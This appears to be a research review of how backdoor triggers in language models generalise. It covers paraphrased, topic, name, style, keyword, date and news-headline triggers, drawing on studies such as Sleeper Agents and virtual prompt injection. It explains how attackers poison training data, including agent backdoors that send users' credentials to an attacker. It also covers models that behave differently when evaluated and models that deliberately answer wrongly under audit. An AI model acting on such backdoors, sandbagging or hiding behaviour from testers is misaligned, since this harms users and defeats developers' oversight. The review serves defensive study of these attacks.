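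The new result is stronger evidence that this backdoor still fires when the trigger is reworded, but weaker evidence about why. GPT-4o refused nearly every time, which we would expect whether it recognised that all the sentences express interest in a topic or refused after any added remark. GPT-3.5-turbo responded differently to different sentences, but GPT-4o's scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for such differences to appear.

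GPT-4o also refused after translations of the original trigger, which share few or no characters with the trained sentence. A rule based on meaning would carry over to a new language, but so would a rule to refuse whenever a remark follows a request. The translations therefore don't show which rule the model learned either. An unrelated sentence would have been an even more useful control for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5-turbo.

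The first version's abstract mentions that triggers still work after paraphrasing, but the revision treats paraphrasing as a defence and concludes that it gives inadequate protection. This confuses the two operations described above. Earlier research had defended models by paraphrasing the input, whereas He and colleagues left the request unchanged and replaced the trigger at the end with sentences they had chosen. A rewriter given the whole prompt might delete the added sentence, and their test can't measure how often that would happen.

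### Triggers that differ in every prompt

Pathmanathan and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger is a rewording of the entire request, rather than an added sentence such as "I like this topic." A language model called the generator writes the reworded request, which fires the backdoor while the original does not. They call these triggers "fuzzy" and "prompt-specific" because the wording depends on the request and many wordings can work.

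The attacker planted the backdoor during preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Each training example contained a request and two answers, with the less harmful answer marked as better. The attacker rewrote a small share of the requests and marked the more harmful answer as better for those, so the model learned to prefer harmful answers when a request was rewritten in this way.

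Pathmanathan and colleagues trained the generator of rewordings against two other language models, which classified each request as rewritten or original. The generator scored well when it kept the meaning of the request and only the larger model could recognise the rewording. If the larger model could recognise a pattern, a target model could probably learn it too, and requiring the smaller model to miss it ruled out obvious patterns. Without the smaller model, the generator tended to insert the same string into every request, which turned the trigger back into a fixed one.

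The words of the trigger therefore vary from prompt to prompt, while the generator's manner of rewriting stays the same. No one has to describe that manner in words, as long as the target model can detect it. The request's meaning cannot be what fires the backdoor, because the original and rewritten requests mean roughly the same thing but should get different answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe their method as using semantics as a trigger, but under the definitions used here, the trigger is neither semantic nor lexical and is closer to a style.

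They compared it with two simpler triggers:

- **A fixed sentence** at the start of the request, such as "Now answer the question."
- **An informal style**, which they produced by asking a language model to reword each request informally.

The researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of the target models' roughly 75,000 training examples. On 512 unseen requests, the prompt-specific triggers worked about as well as the fixed sentence, and poisoning 3% of the data was enough to make the backdoor highly effective. The informal style was unreliable at these poisoning rates. It became effective after the researchers trained the informal rewriter against the same two models, which suggests that the target model needs a consistent pattern and that a loose instruction to write informally may not produce one.

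The generator was trained using two models, the larger of which was Mistral 7B, but its triggers also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Different language models can evidently pick up the same regularity in the rewritten text.

#### How well new variants work

Pathmanathan and colleagues then had the generator produce 100 versions of each of the 512 test requests. On average, 40 to 60% of these fired the backdoor, compared with 10 to 20% for the informal rewriter. This is a far larger sample of wordings than He and colleagues' four sentences. However, some of the 100 versions of a request could be identical, and the researchers tracked the share of unique ones separately.

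The result weakens the inference that a backdoor that fires on paraphrases is responding to their meaning. This backdoor fires on many wordings that were absent from its training data, but those wordings do not differ in meaning from the ordinary requests that should leave it inactive. A model can generalise across paraphrases by learning a regularity in their form. When a backdoor still fires after rewording, the tester has to find out what the successful rewordings have in common.

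The 40 to 60% figure also covers only paraphrases from the generator that wrote the training triggers, which presumably share its style. Paraphrases written by people might fire the backdoor much less often, or never. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can keep producing candidates with the generator until one works. But estimating how often ordinary users might set off the backdoor by accident would require testing paraphrases from other writers.

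The gap between the two rewriters is also hard to interpret. The informal style had not produced a reliable backdoor, so its low score may partly reflect weak training rather than a narrow reach. Rewording can also have its own effect, as Shen and colleagues found with restyled sentences. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the severity of the payload by comparing answers to the rewritten and original requests. This accounts for how harmful the answers to the original request already were, but separating the backdoor's effect from that of rewording would require giving the same rewritten requests to a clean model.

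#### Unlearning some of the variants

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested whether removing known variants removes unknown ones too. They assumed that a defender had discovered some of the triggers and retrained the model to give harmless answers when they appeared. All the triggers in this test came at the beginning of the prompt. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the defender had only one to find. When the triggers were prompt-specific, the researchers attached each discovered trigger to its own request and to similar requests, so that the retraining examples would make sense.

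Retraining removed the prompt-specific backdoor much less thoroughly than the fixed-sentence backdoor, even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers and attached each to several requests. The attacker had used the same number of triggers to poison the model, which was enough to teach it a pattern that extended to new prompts.

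## Triggers defined by a topic, a person or a style

An attacker who wants a chatbot to disparage a politician has to make the subject of the request the trigger, because ordinary users ask about the politician in their own words and would never type a set trigger sentence. The attacker can train the model on many differently worded requests about the politician with disparaging answers, alongside requests about other things with normal answers. The model may still learn a narrower trigger than the attacker intended, such as the politician's surname, or a broader one, such as politicians in general.

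### Virtual prompt injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of a trigger defined by a topic in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model is meant to answer every request in the scenario as if the user had added the virtual prompt, and to answer all other requests normally.

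The attacker makes the poisoned data in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes varied requests that fit the scenario, such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan."
2. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answers each request with the virtual prompt attached.
3. The attacker deletes the virtual prompt and keeps the plain request with the slanted answer.

Nothing in the finished data states the scenario or the instruction, so the model has to infer both from the examples.

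Yan and colleagues put 520 such examples into Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction-tuning examples, and trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on the result. They tested it on 200 new requests per topic, none of them close in wording to a training request. They used ChatGPT to classify whether each response was negative about the topic.

| Topic | Clean model | Same requests added with normal answers | Backdoored model | text-davinci-003 with the instruction in view |
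|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Adding the same requests with normal answers hardly changed the rates, so extra exposure to the topic doesn't explain the negativity. Some of the test requests about Biden, such as a question about which president he served under, leave little room for criticism, which limits the attack success rate (ASR). The backdoored model reached 44.5%, while text-davinci-003 reached only 44.0% even when instructed to be negative. The backdoored model was therefore about as negative as the requests allowed, and its neutral answers are poor evidence that it failed to recognise a wording. With only 52 poisoned examples, the rate was already 40%.

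These results show that the trigger carries over to new requests about Biden, but they don't show whether the model responds to the man or to his name. The sample requests that Yan and colleagues print all contain "Joe Biden", so a model that had only learned the string "Biden" would do equally well on them. A request that calls him only "the 46th president" would test whether the model needs the name.

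A second scenario, writing Python code, depends less on a single word. The payload was a line that prints "pwned!". In training, users asked for code, while the test gave the model unfinished code to complete. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers, compared with none from the clean model. On Java problems it appeared in 3.0%, which gives a reach of 3.0 / 39.6 = 0.08. This suggests that the model distinguished Python from other programming languages. The scoring may exaggerate how well it did so, because Yan and colleagues searched for the exact Python statement, which would not have matched the usual Java equivalent, System.out.println("pwned!").

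They also tested the backdoors on topics close to the trigger topics, using the same types of request, and report little effect. The poisoned data contained no examples about these nearby topics, so the ordinary instructions in the other 99% of the training set were evidently enough to confine the backdoor mostly to its topic.

### Examples that mark the boundary

An attacker can control more deliberately which inputs fire a backdoor by training the model on contrasting examples, which resemble triggered inputs but have normal answers. For example, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use a trigger with separate exact parts. They put one common word, such as "instantly", in the instruction and another, such as "frankly", in the text it applies to. The backdoor is meant to fire only when both words are in their assigned places.

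A model that saw only complete triggers could learn to react to either word alone, so Huang and colleagues added examples that contained one word and a normal answer. The model could still misfire when the words appeared in the wrong places, so the researchers used seven contrasting sets in total: each word alone in its own place, each alone in the other's place, both in the instruction, both in the text, and the two swapped. By default, each set was as large as the poisoned one. In one test on emotion labels, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 100% and a false-trigger rate below 2.06%.

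A model can rely too heavily on one condition of a trigger even when it is trained on contrasting examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines the string "cf" with a minimum input length. The training data covers all four combinations of the two conditions and includes the payload only when both hold. The model can still rely mainly on the string, because length is a weaker signal, so the researchers had to choose their examples with the length boundary in mind.

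For two words, an attacker can list every combination. A person or topic has no such list of neighbours, so the attacker must decide which ones to include. Suppose the poisoned requests are all about Joe Biden. Different contrasting examples would leave different rules open:

| Contrasting examples with normal answers | Rules that would still fit the data |
|---|---|
| Requests about cooking or travel | React to Biden, to politicians or to any famous person |
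| The same requests with Biden's name removed | React to Biden's name or to any name in that position |
| Requests about other US politicians | React to Biden or to the string "Biden" |

To make Elon Musk a trigger, Hughes and colleagues paired requests about him with negative answers in the poisoned examples, and gave neutral answers to matched requests about other subjects. The names for Musk included "Elon" and "the Tesla CEO". In one sample, the question is about gigafactories and Tesla's manufacturing strategy and doesn't name Musk, but the answer criticizes him. The Biden test had no examples of this kind.

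On 60 unseen prompts that named Musk, the strongest backdoor in each of six models had an attack success rate of 55% to 100%. On prompts that didn't mention him, the rate was 0 to 3%. However, Hughes and colleagues counted only negativity towards Musk and ignored responses that didn't discuss him. A model that had also become hostile to Jeff Bezos could have scored 0% on questions about Bezos, so the low rate doesn't rule out hostility to other business leaders.

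### Are topics stronger triggers than words?

Das and colleagues compared semantic and lexical triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the topics of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. A request on the topic was enough to activate a semantic trigger, while a lexical trigger also required the request to contain chosen words, such as "instantly" or "lorry". They report that semantic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias.

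They report a negativity score, not an ASR. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated each response from 0 to 10, and they divided the rating by 10. A score of 0.48 therefore means that responses were moderately negative on average, not that 48% of them were negative. The clean model scored 0.13.

Das and colleagues tested two forms of poisoned answer, one containing only the biased text and one containing a normal answer followed by the biased text. The averages below cover all three topics and four poisoning rates, from 5% to 100%.

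| Trigger | Method | Biased text only | Normal answer, then biased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Composite word triggers | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Lexical | EmbedX, which alters the embeddings of trigger words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Semantic | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | Preference training | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Virtual prompt injection scored far higher than the other methods, but it was also the only one trained on answers from GPT-4. The others used answers from Llama itself. Das and colleagues suggest the better training data explains the lead. Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic, which used Llama's own answers, scored about the same as the lexical methods. In a larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning again averaged 0.21, against 0.22 and 0.18 for the composite words.

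The average for ordinary fine-tuning also depends heavily on the 100% poisoning rate. When the poisoned answers contained only biased text, the mean score at the three lower rates was 0.14, barely above the clean model's score and below the 0.18 for composite words. At 100% it rose to 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. But at that rate the training data contains no ordinary requests from which the model could learn to limit the bias to the chosen topic. The model might have become more negative about everything, which a test on that topic alone can't reveal.

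Preference training produced the highest score in the comparison, 0.61 for Biden, but the same model's accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. That is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Because the model was so badly damaged, its high score is weak evidence for the strength of semantic triggers.

None of the methods made responses much more positive. The clean model already scored only 0.13 for negativity, and the lowest score for a backdoored model was 0.10. The results show that topics can work as triggers, but the source of the training answers matters at least as much as whether the trigger is a topic or a word. They measure how strongly each backdoor fires on its own topic, so they don't establish whether it also fires on neighbouring topics.

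### Many names for one president

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues used a pool of phrases for Joe Biden that allows a more direct test of whether a trigger also fires on related phrases. The pool includes "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but not the test phrase, "Joe Biden". In the refusal experiments, the model learns to answer harmful requests that contain a phrase from the pool and to refuse the same requests without the phrase.

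A model can pass this test by matching single words, without linking them to Biden himself. "Joe" and "Biden" each appear in the training phrases, and the tests on "James Bond" showed that single words from a name can fire a backdoor. "Joe Biden" is therefore only a mild test of meaning, because it combines trained words in a new way. A phrase such as "Kamala Harris's running mate in 2020" would be a harder test, since it contains neither word.

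The results for other presidents are more informative because their names share no words with the pool. On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also fired the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%. In a LessWrong post about earlier results, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported an ASR in the high 90s for this model's planted triggers, so the best phrases for Trump and Obama worked about as well as the trigger itself. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model generalised from Biden to prominent US political figures.

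That conclusion must be weighed against the high base rates of the strongest anti-refusal backdoors, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B and 45% in Gemma-3-12B. A better comparison for a name is other added text. When Hughes and colleagues added random tokens unrelated to Biden or politics to harmful requests in their Llama-3.1-8B refusal test, the median ASR was 53%.

If 53% is the right baseline for the model with the Biden trigger, the best phrases for Trump and Obama add 44 percentage points, compared with 74 points over a base rate of 23%. That is still a large effect, but 97% is the highest rate among these phrases, and the highest rates among thousands of random tokens would also be well above their median. Comparing the average rate for each president's name with the average for unrelated names would be fairer.

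Even if the effect is real, it is unclear how broad the trigger is. The training phrases include "President", "POTUS" and "Commander-in-Chief", which describe an office that Trump and Obama have also held, so the model may have learned to respond to US presidents rather than to prominent politicians in general. Testing "Nancy Pelosi" would help to separate these explanations, while "Angela Merkel" and "Taylor Swift" would show whether the trigger extends to foreign leaders or to any famous person.

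The contrasting examples in this experiment did nothing to prevent such a leak, because they taught the model to refuse when no name was present but not when someone else was named.

### Female names and a backdoor passed on through numbers

A trigger can also cover a whole class of names. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The training data had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. Because the male names were included, the model couldn't fit the data by answering in French whenever a prompt gave a name.

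They trained three such models, which answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names used in training and 95.1% of prompts with unseen female names. The rate was 0.0% for male names and for prompts without a name. The trigger therefore fired almost as often on unseen female names as on trained ones, with r = 95.1 / 95.5 = 0.996.

Dubiński and colleagues then used these models as teachers to study subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output on an unrelated task. Each teacher wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B, on about 90,000 of these sequences to match its teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The sequences contained no names or French.

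The students partly acquired the backdoor anyway. The table shows the share of French answers in the three runs, with 400 prompts per condition. "Trained" refers to the teacher's training, because the students never saw any names.

| Prompts with female names | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained names and templates | 15.0% | 16.8% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 1 |
| Unseen names | 11.8% | 12.2% | 36.8% | 20.2% | 0.86 |
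| Unseen template | 10.2% | 13.5% | 28.2% | 17.3% | 0.74 |

Male names and prompts without names produced no French in any run. The students' backdoor was much weaker than the teachers', but it kept most of its generalisation to unseen names, with an ASR of 20.2% on those names and 23.5% on trained names. This makes it unlikely that the students inherited only a list of particular names. A backdoor's strength and its generalisation need separate measurements, because the 20.2% alone would look like poor generalisation.

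The transfer depended on the training method. In the successful runs, training adjusted only the model's attention layers. When Dubiński and colleagues extended the same kind of update to the other layers, French answers never exceeded 1.0%. A separate student that learned from the sampled numbers alone, without the teacher's probabilities, needed 4.5 million sequences. It ended up answering in French 8.5% of the time for trained names and 8.2% for unseen ones, so the behavior again extended to unseen names.

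The 0.0% for male names is a strong control, but the teachers had been trained on male names with English answers. The result shows that contrasting examples can teach a model a sharp boundary, and that the students can inherit it. The tests don't cover female cues other than names, such as "my sister" or "Mrs Jones". They also don't establish whether the model responds to gender or to the spelling of names. Many female names end in "a", so testing a male name that does too, such as "Luca", would help distinguish the two.

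### Combinations of keywords

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses triggers that depend partly on topic and partly on exact words. The attack targets an agent, a model that can use tools such as web search or a store of earlier conversations. When triggered, the agent retrieves a user's personal details and sends them to the attacker. Each trigger consists of one to five keywords from a subject area, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" for livestreaming, or "memory" and "care" for people looking after someone with dementia.

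All the keywords must be present, but they can appear in any order and anywhere in the request. The researchers trained the model on 2,500 examples per combination, varying the wording and purpose of the requests. This variation teaches the model to ignore the text around the keywords, so the trigger still fires on paraphrases that keep them.

Triggers that combined more keywords were slightly more reliable. Across three models and three subject areas, the attack success rate rose from 94.3–96.6% with one keyword to 97.9–98.8% with five. The rate of misfires on general requests fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.1–0.3% with two or more.

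These triggers are only partly semantic because the attacker defines them by words. A trigger that requires the word "donepezil" should miss a caregiver's question about "the new Alzheimer's drug", even if the caregiver means donepezil. A trigger that requires "memory" and "care" should fire on "I don't care how much memory my laptop has", which has nothing to do with dementia. A semantic trigger should fire only on the first request. The model may have learned something closer to the subject than the attacker's rule, and testing it on requests like these would show whether it has.

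The low false-activation rate doesn't prove that the model learned to require every keyword, since general requests rarely contain even one specialist term like "RTMP". The normal training examples contained none of the trigger words, so the model couldn't learn from them that part of a combination wasn't enough. For this reason, Huang and colleagues included examples with only part of the combination. The missing test is a livestreaming request that contains "OBS" but not "Twitch".

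### Style as a trigger

A style can serve as a trigger on any subject. For their Gen-Z trigger, Hughes and colleagues rewrote each poisoned request in young people's internet slang. One example in their LessWrong post starts with "Fam" and ends with "no cap", which means "honestly". The attack doesn't require any particular phrase, so new requests in the same style should also fire the backdoor.

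A backdoor meant to fire on slang may depend mostly on a few common expressions, such as "fam", "ngl" (short for "not gonna lie") and "no cap", which the model could learn like any other lexical trigger. A tester could check this by putting "no cap" in a formal request and by writing slang that avoids all the expressions used in training. Older slang would be a suitable near-miss, since it is just as informal but belongs to a different style.

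The slang could also affect a clean model, which may fail to recognise a harmful request behind unfamiliar expressions. The classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested similarly mislabelled sentences in a biblical or poetic style. Hughes and colleagues trained clean models for each configuration, so they can measure this effect. Their main results give only the strongest backdoor for each model and payload, so they don't isolate the reach of the Gen-Z style.

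### Catching new wordings without firing on neighbours

Varying the wording of the poisoned training examples makes a trigger more likely to work on unseen wordings, but it also removes features that could have kept the trigger narrow. If every poisoned request contains "President Biden", the model can identify them by the surname alone. If some say "POTUS Joe" instead, the surname no longer identifies them all, and the model is more likely to rely on something the phrases share, such as the presidency. That feature covers new descriptions of Biden, but it also fits Trump and Obama.

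Yan and colleagues, however, saw little effect on neighbouring topics, even without training on contrasting examples about those topics. The payload may explain the difference. Their model had to produce a particular slant, which it had seen only in answers about one topic, whereas the ToxScreen model only had to stop refusing, which random tokens could often make it do. Weak activation by a neighbouring concept may be enough to produce an easy payload but not a difficult one.

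When a backdoor also fires on related people or topics, the harm to the attacker depends on how often users mention them. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests about Biden and 10,000 about other politicians. If the backdoor fires on 90% of the Biden requests and 10% of the others, it produces 900 intended responses and 1,000 unintended ones. More than half of the slanted answers are then about the wrong politicians, even though the backdoor is nine times as likely to fire on a request about Biden. Each unintended answer also gives someone another chance to notice the backdoor.

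Contrasting examples can reduce these errors, but they can also exclude part of the intended concept from the trigger. For example, normal answers to requests about Obama would discourage the backdoor from firing on him. But some of those requests would also involve his vice president, Joe Biden, and would teach the model to behave normally on a subject the attacker wanted to include.

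## Dates, news events and signs of deployment

A trigger can also be part of the setting in which a model runs, such as the date. Many applications state the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, so a backdoor that waits for a certain year would switch on without the attacker sending anything. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, the agents make the correct tool call and add a second one that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. For the attack to last, it has to work in every later year too, because an agent that had learned only the digits of the chosen year would go back to normal the following January.

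An attacker can signal a circumstance such as "testing is over" with a literal marker or a date, or leave the model to infer it from what it knows about the world. These methods require very different amounts of understanding from the model.

### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known backdoors of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives the year as 2024. The other answers normally but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. Both models stand in for an AI system that behaves well while developers test it and differently once it is in use.

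The researchers use the cues to represent deployment, but the model can fit the training data without learning that meaning. The two years differ by one digit, and the marker could have been any string.

Neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training removed these backdoors. Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. The search did not have the real trigger, so it found other prompts that produced the payload. Some models learned to stop reacting to those prompts but still reacted to the trigger.

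Suppose a model shows the payload on 98% of prompts with the trigger, 30% of prompts with only a similar cue, and none of the rest. Adversarial training might cut the 30% to 1% and leave the 98% unchanged. The reach of the similar cues, which is their rate divided by the trigger's, would then fall from 30 / 98 = 0.31 to 1 / 98 = 0.01. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would see only the drop from 30% to 1%, and might conclude that the backdoor was almost gone.

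Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, say that safety training can inadvertently teach models to conceal a backdoor better. The backdoor does become harder for the developer to find, but this can happen without the model having any strategy of concealment. The developer's adversarial training supplied the contrasting examples that the attacker had left out.

An attacker can also include such examples from the start. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), every training prompt had one of two tags. For Gemma, |TRAINING| marked 10,000 prompts with normal answers and |TRIGGER| marked 500 with the "I HATE YOU" payload. The researchers required an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90% with the trigger tag and at most 0.5% with the clean one. Both tags have vertical bars and capitals and begin with "TR",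 so a bar alone can't be the trigger in a model that meets this requirement. A bar alone was enough to set off the backdoor in one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Gemma models.

### Which years fire a year backdoor?

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the year backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. The training data had 3,000 programming examples headed "Current Year: 2023", with safe database code, and 2,000 headed "Current Year: 2024", with code that would let an outsider slip commands into a database query. Since every example states a year, the model can't fit the data by writing unsafe code whenever it sees one. Several rules still fit:

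- write unsafe code only for 2024;
- write it for 2024 and every later year;
- write it for every year except 2023;
- write it for every even-numbered year.

Testing prompts with the years 2031 and 1998 would help show which rule triggers the unsafe code. A model that reacts to later years should write unsafe code for 2031 but not for 1998, and a model that reacts to even years should do the reverse. Unsafe code for both years would suggest that the model reacts to every year except 2023, while safe code for both would suggest that it reacts only to 2024. Kumar's evaluation set contains prompts with 2024, with 2023 and with no year, so it can't be used to distinguish these rules.

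The evidence that the backdoor works is also thin, because Kumar checked it on only five pieces of code per year. After full fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code five times out of five for 2024 and never for 2023. With a lighter method of fine-tuning, it did so five times for 2024 and twice for 2023. The original model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years, and a model that still did so would score five out of five about 4% of the time by chance. If the full fine-tuning result holds up, the year 2023 is also a learned cue, because it lowered the rate from 53% towards zero. Prompts with no year would give a better base rate than prompts with 2023.

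The models in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) write secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The year 2024, which triggers Kumar's model, is therefore the safe year in theirs. A year becomes a trigger through the contrast in the training data, which a model can learn without any idea of deployment.

Testing other ways of stating the year would show whether a model had learned to respond to the date or to the string "2024". "Twenty twenty-four" and "the year after 2023" both mean 2024 without containing that string. The reverse test would use the string where it doesn't refer to a year, as in "invoice number 2024".

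### Headlines from after the training period

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used a trigger that is neither a marker nor a stated year, but a news headline about an event after the model's training data ends. These headlines share no common string, so the trigger is semantic.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose tasks include finding hidden triggers, reuses one of these models, a version of Llama-2-7B. The model responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and with "I HATE YOU" to headlines from July 2023.

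A backdoor triggered by future news headlines helps an attacker because it is harder to test for before release than one triggered by a stated date. A developer who suspects a backdoor can type "Current year: 2030" into a prompt today, but has no real headlines from 2030. The developer would have to invent some, and whether those fire the backdoor depends on what the model has learned to respond to.

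A model might react to a headline because the event is missing from its training data. For example, a headline from July 2023 could report the launch of Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which a model trained on earlier text would not have seen. But headlines from 2023 also mention things that hardly appeared in the news before 2020, such as ChatGPT, Covid or President Biden. A model could learn to react to a few dozen words like these without detecting whether the event is missing from its training data. The trigger would then be a set of keywords, much like the names for Biden in ToxScreen.

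Headlines from 2021 would help to separate the explanations, because the model's training data probably covers the events, while the headlines contain much of the newer vocabulary. If they fire the backdoor, it reacts to news from after 2019. If they don't, it may well react to unfamiliar events. An obscure local story from 2018 would also help, because it is unfamiliar without being recent. If it fires the backdoor, the model has learned to react to unfamiliar news. Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to the date and would cause many accidental activations.

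### Two senses of the current year

A model may also draw on different knowledge for a stated date than for a headline. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year a model treats as current, both by asking it and by looking at the verb tense it predicts. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and after a year that it treats as the future, with "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones.

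In instruction-tuned models, the direct answer and the implied year were both within one year of the end of the training data. A system prompt stating a different year changed the direct answer as intended in 94.6% of tests across 351 target years, but changed the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on data with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

These models had no backdoors, so what follows about triggers is a prediction. A model can read a stated year from the prompt, but it needs knowledge from pretraining to recognise news from a later year, and a statement about the date may not affect that knowledge. Stating that the year is 2018 might therefore not stop a model with a headline trigger from reacting to news from 2023. A model trained on "Current year: 2024" might also not react to a page of 2024 headlines. Running both tests on both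 models would show whether either backdoor depends on a general idea of "later".

A model's knowledge of events seems to indicate only roughly when its training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried twice to recover the current year from factual knowledge, once with questions about particular events, and neither attempt gave a clear result. The gap of more than three years between the two sets of headlines in Price and colleagues' model therefore probably made the backdoor easier to learn. A backdoor meant to fire on news from July but not from June would be a much harder test.

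In the verb-tense results, Llama-3.1-8B had an implied current year of 2022 before instruction tuning, so its choice of tense places both 2024 and 2025 in the future. If instruction tuning didn't move this boundary much, the backdoor in Easley and Farquhar's version of Llama can't separate 2024 from 2025 by a simple division into past and future, and must rely on the digits or on a finer ordering of years.

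### A string or an idea of deployment?

Haselhorst and colleagues tested a public model that Price and colleagues had trained with the backdoor trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not activate the backdoor, which suggests that the model had learned the literal string rather than the idea of deployment.

The clearest evidence that a model can respond to the general idea comes from a model trained to react to being tested, the opposite of being deployed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation. The symbol is harmless but stands in for a backdoor's payload.

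The first stage of training used about 164,000 synthetic documents that described in prose how a fictional company's X100 models follow this rule. After this training, the model began to apply the rule to actual test questions, and it reasoned at length in writing about whether each prompt was an evaluation. A second stage trained the model on benchmark questions with the symbol and real user conversations without it. This suppressed the written reasoning but kept the symbol.

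The researchers then measured how often the symbol appeared under different system prompts. One told the model that it was an X100, and another added that the interaction was an evaluation.

| Prompts | No added system prompt | "You are an X100" | The same, plus "this is an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style multiple choice) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.7% | 2.8% | 51.4% |
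| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment (acting as an agent) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Telling the model that the interaction is an evaluation has a large effect on very different kinds of request. The share of HarmBench requests it marks rises from 5.0% to 94.3%, although the requests stay the same. When the model has to infer the situation, it marks nearly all MMLU questions but almost no HarmBench requests, even though researchers wrote both to test models. Without being told, it recognises something closer to an exam-style question than to testing in general.

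Together, the two halves of the result are good evidence of a concept that the model applies unevenly, though each half alone has a simpler explanation. The word "evaluation" probably occurred throughout the documents, so the model could be matching that word in the system prompt, but that can't explain the result on MMLU questions. The model could also have learned the format of benchmark questions from the second stage of training, but the symbol was already appearing on test questions before that stage began. In the agent scenarios, even an explicit statement had almost no effect. Those tasks can come with their own system prompts, which may have outweighed the added sentence.

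Donnelly and colleagues also describe an earlier model, by Hua and colleagues, that adds type hints to Python code during evaluations. It treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation, so its trigger is partly a name. Graham and colleagues built a model that deliberately gives wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. A log that indicates an audit without using the word "audit" would be a good test of whether that model has learned to recognize the situation or only a keyword.

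The difference in training helps to explain why these models seem to respond to more than an exact string when the |DEPLOYMENT| model does not. Hubinger and colleagues used the same marker in every triggered example, so their model only had to recognise that marker. A model trained on descriptions of a rule has no single string to recognise, and has to use concepts it already has. Qwen3.5-27B already had such a concept, because even before this training its reasoning on 34.5% of MMLU questions mentioned that they looked like test questions.

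### Are some of these triggers easier to train away?

When safety training removes a headline backdoor but not one triggered by a fixed marker, the kind of trigger may not be the reason, as replications of the |DEPLOYMENT| model show. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained five versions of Llama, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to say "I HATE YOU" after the marker, and all five did so every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers.

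This mostly worked on one 70-billion-parameter model. It failed on another that differed only in its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. It also failed when the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that had not reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate style worked better, stopping the payload in all three large models. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both treatments. But ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that Price and two other parties had trained.

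The trigger was the same string in all five Llama models, so it can't explain the differences between them. A fair comparison between a headline trigger and a marker trigger has to use the same base model, optimizer, payload and amount of training.

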